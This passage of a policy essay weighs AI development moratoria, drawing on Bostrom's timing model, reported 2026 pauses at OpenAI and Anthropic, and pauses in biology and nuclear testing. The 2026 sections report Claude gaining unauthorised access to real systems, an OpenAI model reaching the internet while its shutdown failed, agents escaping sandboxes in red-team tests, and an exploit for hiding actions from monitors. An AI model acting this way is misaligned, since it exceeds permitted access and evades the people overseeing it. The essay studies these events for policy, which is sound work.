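|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk is high and research is slow but not useless. If research barely helps, waiting mostly means that more people die of other causes first. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should wait longer. A shorter wait makes sense if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer.

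The biggest assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people now alive count. Bostrom intended to add an analysis that included future generations, but he said when he posted the paper on a forum that it might never get done. He also told a critic there that he wouldn't defend the narrower view as the correct one. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom still read the paper as an argument for acceleration and called that position abhorrent.

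Interests differ even among living people, since an old or seriously ill person gains from an early launch while a healthy young one has time to wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), a forerunner of Bostrom's model, Damon Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that selfish decision-makers would accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

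### A pause now, or a short one later

Bostrom also divides the future into the periods before and after developers can build human-level AI. He expects safety research to advance moderately in the first period. Once the system exists, researchers can experiment on it and use it as an assistant, so progress should be very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. On those assumptions, the best pause usually falls between building the system and deploying it widely, and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some versions, reaching that point sooner is better. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept one when it matters.

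This result depends on Bostrom's assumption that safety research progresses in a burst once the system is finished. Without that burst, a month of delay beforehand would be worth as much as a month afterwards.

Barnett's argument applies to the same moment. Restraint is hardest once the system that Bostrom wants researchers to study exists, because somebody can steal it, copy it or use it to build a successor. A late pause therefore needs secure weights and strict limits on internal use, and governments have to prepare both in advance. Bostrom's argument is about when to pause, so it is compatible with Barnett's early preparations, but a government that waits for the critical stage without preparing may have no means of pausing.

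In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the best time for a leader to pause alone depends on how fast development would go after AI fully automates coding. The leader does best to pause as soon as that happens if the remaining development would take 18 months, but about 15 months later if it would take 36. Nobody will know at the time how fast development will go.

Bostrom partly avoids this problem by replacing a fixed date with a policy. In one version of his model, developers don't know how risky their system is, and test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. These hypothetical tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

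Bostrom and Gan both assume how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so neither model can establish that a pause would work. In Gan's example, the danger starts at 75% and a year of safety research cuts it by almost two-thirds. With those figures, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of between three and four years, even though it ignores future generations. But the leader in Gan's model can pause alone for only one year, and the agreement lasts little more than a year and a half unless monitoring gets cheaper or chip production stops.

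## What happened when AI companies paused in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their AI development twice. The pauses were short and on terms the companies chose, but they give some evidence about things that modelers like Gan and Bostrom have to assume, such as what developers do with the extra time.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
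|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude's break-ins during security tests | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
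| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security testing with AI agents | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of the next model | Small-scale research | At least six weeks |

Companies also took smaller measures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause in staff access to a model built for long tasks, which had failed in ways that the company's tests didn't catch. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced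 models and limited internal use of another. Holding back a release protects customers, but the company can still use the model to build the next one unless it also restricts internal use.

### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI's first response to the attack was broader than the two-week halt. On July 20 it shut down a service its training jobs relied on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

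OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes how the company used the pause. It isolated risky jobs, tested its defences by attacking them, and extended its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous. Many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work went first. OpenAI was therefore redirecting effort through the order in which it resumed work, as well as through staffing.

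Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety. The company restarted its largest planned run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

The new monitoring may delay OpenAI longer than the halt did. The company estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, so a fixed number of chips can do about a sixth less of that inference. If all capability research consisted of monitored inference and computing power grew fourfold a year, the formula for redirected computing power would give a delay of 1.6 months. The real delay must be shorter, because research also uses computing power in other ways, but it could still exceed two weeks.

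### Eleven days in September

In August, some people had doubted that a temporary pause would be enough. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the laboratories had found the problem more widespread and longer-term than they first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

About three weeks after the largest run restarted, another OpenAI model reached the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). After the summer's work, OpenAI evidently still had no reliable way to stop a run.

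This time OpenAI also halted internal inference on its frontier models. This matters because METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to researchers' use of AI. A company that pauses only training can still speed up its research by having its best model write code.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors. It repaired the flaws, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on October 1.

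The exercise is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, and Brotli's developers have since published a record of the flaw. The exercise also shows why a moratorium might exempt some inference, because OpenAI needed capable agents to test its defences.

The restart was less open to scrutiny. OpenAI disclosed it on October 23, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported on a pilot review, earlier in the year, of OpenAI's internal systems. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR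 and Redwood had not verified this.

### Anthropic's narrower pause

Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after disclosing in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It also briefly stopped its own tests of these models, and for several weeks it suspended higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring tools.

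Pausing evaluations prevents another accident during testing, but if training continues, the company knows less about models that are still improving. Anthropic had reason to want better tests before it went on, and later admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment. It added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but said that the most worrying behaviour was still difficult to find before release.

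Anthropic continued training, and METR found that it had completed runs for three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October, The Indian Express reported. METR was reviewing the company's data from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In the earlier documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's progress was estimated at 1.7 times its former rate. METR estimated 1.9 times and attributed the difference to including newer, unreleased models.

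Any slowdown from the pause was too small to show up in the best outside measurement available, but that doesn't prove the pause had no effect. The models might have been better, or finished sooner, without it, and a growth rate estimated over a year can't isolate the effect of a few weeks. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement.

### Who moved, and what they fixed

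By the end of August, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that product teams had stopped developing new features and that pretraining researchers were working on safeguards and security. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work, but the company both set the criteria and judged whether teams had met them.

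The transfers of product engineers began in April, according to Fortune (2026), before the incidents that prompted the summer's pauses. Those engineers were building features for customers, so moving them slowed product development more than frontier development. The autumn transfers are more relevant to a training moratorium because Anthropic took dozens of technical employees mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. In November it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

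If none of these groups overlap, they total somewhat under 300 people, or about 5% of the Anthropic staff Trask counted on LinkedIn in July. The loss to capability research depends on whether the company refilled the posts and how much of the work Claude could take over.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of what Anthropic's staff did. They built restricted computing clusters to make the weights of the most sensitive models harder to steal, replaced outside software with the company's own, and revised training data and environments to improve alignment. Anthropic also began to assess major algorithmic advances before using them in training, to see whether they would make models harder to monitor.

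The company reported more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed, a figure Amodei said was representative of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. The count doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, and fixing a flaw in a company's network doesn't change what a model tries to do. The alignment work is closer to the concerns behind a moratorium, but Anthropic has no comparable figure for it.

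### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining comes closest to a planned moratorium, because the company stopped a specified activity in advance instead of reacting to an accident. Amodei said the company aimed to meet a higher standard of safety. He considered six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in eleven.

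The actual loss should be smaller, because the pause stops only one stage of development. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research is continuing. Such research can produce more efficient algorithms, which would make the postponed run more productive. Post-training of existing models can also continue.

The company could also afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. A smaller developer with less money might find six idle weeks much harder to survive.

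### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI published an independent METR review of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning a similar review of its own incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. An incident review can show why a company paused, but not whether it stopped everything it claimed to stop.

Embedded evaluators are better placed to check that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to that of employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the team had six people, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team had no access to customer data, legally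 privileged information or the design of the models. The evaluators could presumably still tell whether a large pretraining run had started.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which critics say threatens the evaluators' independence.

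METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the embedded team's work, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But it provides some outside evidence of what continued at Anthropic. The public still relies mainly on the companies' own statements to know what stopped, how many people moved and how many flaws they fixed.

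### The promises that came before

Anthropic had weakened its best-known promise to pause before these pauses took place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the 2023 pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause when it lacked adequate safeguards if it also lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

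Competition is the pressure a conditional pause has to withstand, so this was a major retreat. The November delay shows that Anthropic will still hold back without that pledge. But a six-week delay fits within a lead of a few months, so it doesn't show whether the company would pause if that meant falling behind.

Scaling policies also need somebody to decide that a model has reached a threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, from her reading of Anthropic's policy and METR's report, that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. A voluntary policy does not oblige the company to accept an outside expert's reading.

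Amodei's remaining promise is to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find out in time. The objection is serious because Anthropic's audits failed to reveal Claude's behaviour before release.

OpenAI's August pause was closer to a scaling policy in operation. One trigger was early evidence that Astra might cross the critical cybersecurity threshold already set in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI concluded that it needed measures beyond the framework and planned to revise it. The company worked out much of its response, including the conditions for resuming, as it went along.

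### What the companies paid, and what rivals did

OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. The claims are plausible, since expensive chips and researchers sat idle or were moved to other work, but both companies have a reason to emphasise the cost when they ask for rules that would bind their competitors.

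Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped releasing models for long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. By the end of November, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a high rating for self-improvement, according to Diario TI. Google released Gemini 4 that autumn, and Meta itself chose to delay one Muse model. METR's tests of public models also found rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

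A pause that bound every developer would spare each of them most of this competitive disadvantage, so the companies that paused may have lost more than an individual company would under a general moratorium. But enforcing a moratorium would be harder than their experience suggests, because a company has little reason to evade a pause that it can end whenever it likes.

The US government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models that summer limited access to finished models, so they do not show how a developer would respond if inspectors ordered it to halt a training run, or whether a court would uphold the order.

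The pauses were also too short to test the main worries about a long moratorium. If computing power grows fivefold a year, it grows by only about 5% in 11 days and 20% in six weeks. A company can absorb increases that small without the sudden jump that Belrose feared. Researchers who would wait a few weeks for their old work to resume might leave if the wait were several years. Customers who hardly noticed these pauses might also lose patience with models that never improved.

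## Moratoria in biology and nuclear testing

Three older moratoria give better evidence on whether people comply with a long pause and whether anyone ends it. One covered experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), another research that makes viruses more dangerous, and the third nuclear tests. They lasted between seven months and just over three years.

| Design choice | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Virus research, 2014–17 | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 |
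|---|---|---|---|
| What it limited | Two types of experiment | New US funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | All nuclear test explosions |
| Trigger | Scientists' worries about a new technique | Accidents at federal laboratories | Talks on a permanent ban |
| Duration | About 7 months | 38 months, against a plan of under 12 | 34 months, after a first American promise of 12 |
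| Exemptions | All other recombinant DNA work | Most tests of natural viruses; urgent health or security work | None |
| Whom it bound | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | Researchers with federal money | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union, each by its own promise |
| Who checked | Nobody formally | The funding agencies | Each side's own intelligence services |
| Exit | A meeting early in 1975 | A new federal policy | None agreed |

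### How the recombinant DNA pause got an end date

By 1974 biologists could insert foreign DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Two years earlier, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had given up a plan to insert genes from a tumour virus. But other scientists were now requesting the materials for the same kind of experiment, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Since his own restraint had not stopped them, he and ten colleagues appealed to the whole field.

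In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science* that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently. Experiments with other animal DNA needed careful thought but could continue. Berg and his colleagues described the danger as "potential rather than demonstrated" and accepted that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

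The condition for ending the deferral was vague. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading, and nobody was responsible for deciding when that had happened. But the letter called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a time to revisit the question. Many scientists protested, yet they all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that several signatories did this kind of work themselves, and that anyone who ignored the request would have had trouble publishing the results.

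About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that still had to wait.

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
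|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism, unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in nature | Restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Negative air pressure, and bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
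| High | Possible severe damage | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous organisms, toxin genes, large cultures that could make harmful products | Not to be done with existing methods |

Participants at the meeting also identified a technical solution, which was to build bacteria and carrier DNA that hardly multiply outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues thought this might improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". Some of these were still in development, so the experiments that needed them could not yet resume. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that made containment a condition of its grants. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the Asilomar rules as the model for the current NIH guidelines but notes that the conference's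 wider implications remain controversial.

This scheme is an early version of the capability gates that Amodei proposes. Its rules started strict, and scientists were to adjust them as they learned more. But a biologist knows in advance which organism's DNA she will insert, whereas an AI developer can only forecast a model's abilities. AI developers also have no equivalent of a weakened bacterium, which would be a model that researchers could study fully but that couldn't function if it escaped.

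### The funding pause on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2012 two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Akst writes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that this prompted a year-long halt to H5N1 research.

The U.S. Government (2014) announced a broader pause on October 17 of that year, after the accidents at its own laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or able to spread more easily between them through the air. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

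In an FAQ that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped work under existing contracts but had only asked researchers with existing grants to pause. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them had received exceptions allowing them to continue, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

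Researchers complained at once about what the pause covered. The virologist Kanta Subbarao said it would stop work towards a small-animal model of MERS during an outbreak. The flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said the NIH had also told her to stop tracking circulating flu viruses, according to KBIA (2014). In its November answers, the government said that surveillance should generally continue.

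Others thought the pause covered too little. It applied to experiments that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous, so somebody had to predict each experiment's result. An NIH committee allowed coronavirus experiments linked to a laboratory in Wuhan, China, because it judged that they didn't meet the definition. Some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful to mice with human genes, according to U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the issue (*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*). Officials have disputed that the work was gain-of-function research. A capability gate that applied before training would invite similar disputes.

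The government planned to spend six months on expert advice and three on writing a policy. The advisers took about 20 months and commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. Writing the policy took another 18 months, and the NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017. This pause is the best precedent for a moratorium that ends when a government has written new rules, as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill would. Such a condition gives the government work to do during the pause but no reason to finish it quickly.

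Under the new framework, a group in the health department would review proposals to create or use especially dangerous enhanced pathogens. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes eight criteria, including justified risks, a capable laboratory and the lack of an equally effective but safer method. The group has reviewed only four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. It approved, with changes, two projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and they received funding in 2019. It rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. The reviews clearly affected these projects, but so few reviews could mean either that dangerous proposals were rare or that the definition missed them.

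Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had supported the pause, called the framework a small step forward. He pointed out that researchers could always meet the criterion about safer methods by asking a narrow enough question. For example, they can find out whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets only by doing the dangerous experiment, although the answer may not be very useful. AI developers could exploit an exemption for safety research in the same way, by asking a question that they can answer only by training a larger model. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, wanted to see the framework working before the moratorium ended. Michael Osterholm, a former government adviser, worried that the framework didn't settle how to publish dangerous results.

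The dispute returned after the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any biological agent, not just three kinds of virus. The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. Lipsitch, who favours stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. ASM, a microbiologists' society, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

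### Nuclear testing without agreed inspection

In 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests while the three nuclear powers negotiated a ban in Geneva. Time reported that the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing permanently right away and discuss inspection later. The governments never settled that disagreement, but by late autumn all three had stopped testing.

The United States first suspended nuclear testing for one year. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspensions by two months, and the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing until another country did. Time magazine observed that the United States then had to either let the suspension continue or test first and suffer a propaganda defeat.

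Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from its fallout, but seismographs couldn't reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The moratorium still lasted nearly three years. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a game in which two countries race if there is no monitoring. The game doesn't include the blame that would fall on whichever nuclear power openly resumed testing first, which gave each of them a reason to wait.

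That reason weakened. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to allow tests of small battlefield weapons, and says pressure on both sides ended the moratorium. In a July 1961 Gallup poll, Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume nuclear testing, and began on September 1. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had presumably prepared for them while the moratorium was in force. American intelligence learned of the announcement in advance, and officials used the warning to draft a reply, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The White House statement blamed the Soviet Union for wrecking the talks, but the tests went ahead. Kennedy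 ordered underground tests on September 5. He did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, after trying again for an agreement.

Better monitoring could not have prevented a withdrawal that the Soviet Union announced openly, but it might have revealed the preparations. An AI agreement would face the same problem if a government stayed within the cap while preparing a huge training run.

The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them without inspectors on Soviet or American territory. Underground tests stayed legal because the governments had failed to agree on a complete ban. Public anxiety about fallout eased, but both superpowers continued to develop weapons through underground tests.

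Even this simple limit produced borderline cases. Underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas that crossed a border, and the National Security Archive (2013) reports that a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both superpowers public criticism over possible breaches. This protected the treaty but also meant the public heard less about how well the parties were complying.

### Did the names affect the opposition?

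The 1974 letter asked scientists to defer experiments. *Time* called this a "temporary ban", the Asilomar statement called it a "pause", and historians call it a moratorium. The scientists who protested objected to losing particular experiments, and nothing suggests that a different word would have satisfied them.

The government called its 2014 measure a "funding pause", but the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* called it a "moratorium". Subbarao also used that word, but her complaint was about MERS. The 2026 policy has "stopping" in its title, and scientists again complained mainly about its scope, which was much wider and less clear than in 2014. The name of the prohibited activity may matter more than the name of the measure. The new policy's term for the banned work, "dangerous gain-of-function research", makes the policy's opponents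 sound as if they are defending dangerous research.

Opponents of another nuclear testing moratorium criticized it by adding an adjective to the word. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a return to an "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*. He objected to the lack of inspections, which the governments could not have fixed by renaming the moratorium. None of these cases had a comparison group that heard a different name, so they can't rule out that the name had a smaller effect on public opinion.

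### How far the comparisons with AI hold

The temporary moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed after 34 months, and governments then negotiated a separate treaty of unlimited duration banning above-ground tests. Matthew Barnett's description of that ban as a temporary moratorium that became permanent therefore doesn't fit well. His other example, genetic engineering, includes some lasting bans, but scientists lifted most of the recombinant DNA moratorium after seven months. The 2014 pause also ended, though very late. Barnett could fairly cite the 2026 funding ban as evidence that a government can reimpose a restriction years after lifting it. Still, these three cases give little support to his fear that nobody would end a pause.

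Supporters of a pause have also overstated the comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter listed gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had paused. The US government did pause some funding for this research between 2014 and 2017, but one government withholding money from 21 projects is much more limited than stopping a global industry.

The main difference is that AI companies have commercial interests to protect that the biologists did not have. The number of actors matters less. Fewer companies train frontier models than there were laboratories interested in recombinant DNA, and a few American companies could meet more easily than 150 biologists. The nuclear moratorium depended on three governments, and it survived France's first test in 1960, although France had not joined.

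Money is a bigger obstacle to a moratorium on AI training than it was to the pauses in biology. The Asilomar statement noted that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, so a delay meant that scientists lost publications and perhaps a discovery, but no existing product. The US government could stop gain-of-function research by withholding its own grants. AI companies have customers, private investors and computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments would have to use the law or control of chips to have similar power over them.

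The nuclear case is most useful for showing how visibility affects a treaty. A large pretraining run is relatively easy to detect, like an atmospheric test, while post-training and research into better algorithms are harder to detect, like underground tests. A treaty that limits only visible work may last, but development will continue in whatever it leaves out. The 1963 treaty still reduced fallout, because fallout came from the tests it banned. A treaty on pretraining would not guarantee a similar benefit if the most dangerous abilities came from post-training.

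AI also changes faster than governments usually write rules. If computing power grew fivefold a year, it would grow about 2.6-fold during a pause as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium, and about 160-fold during one as long as the 38-month gain-of-function pause. A 38-month pause ending in December 2026 would have begun in October 2023, when GPT-4 was still OpenAI's best model. Officials who spent that time writing safety standards for GPT-4 would finish with rules for a model that developers could by then easily surpass, using far more computing power and better algorithms.
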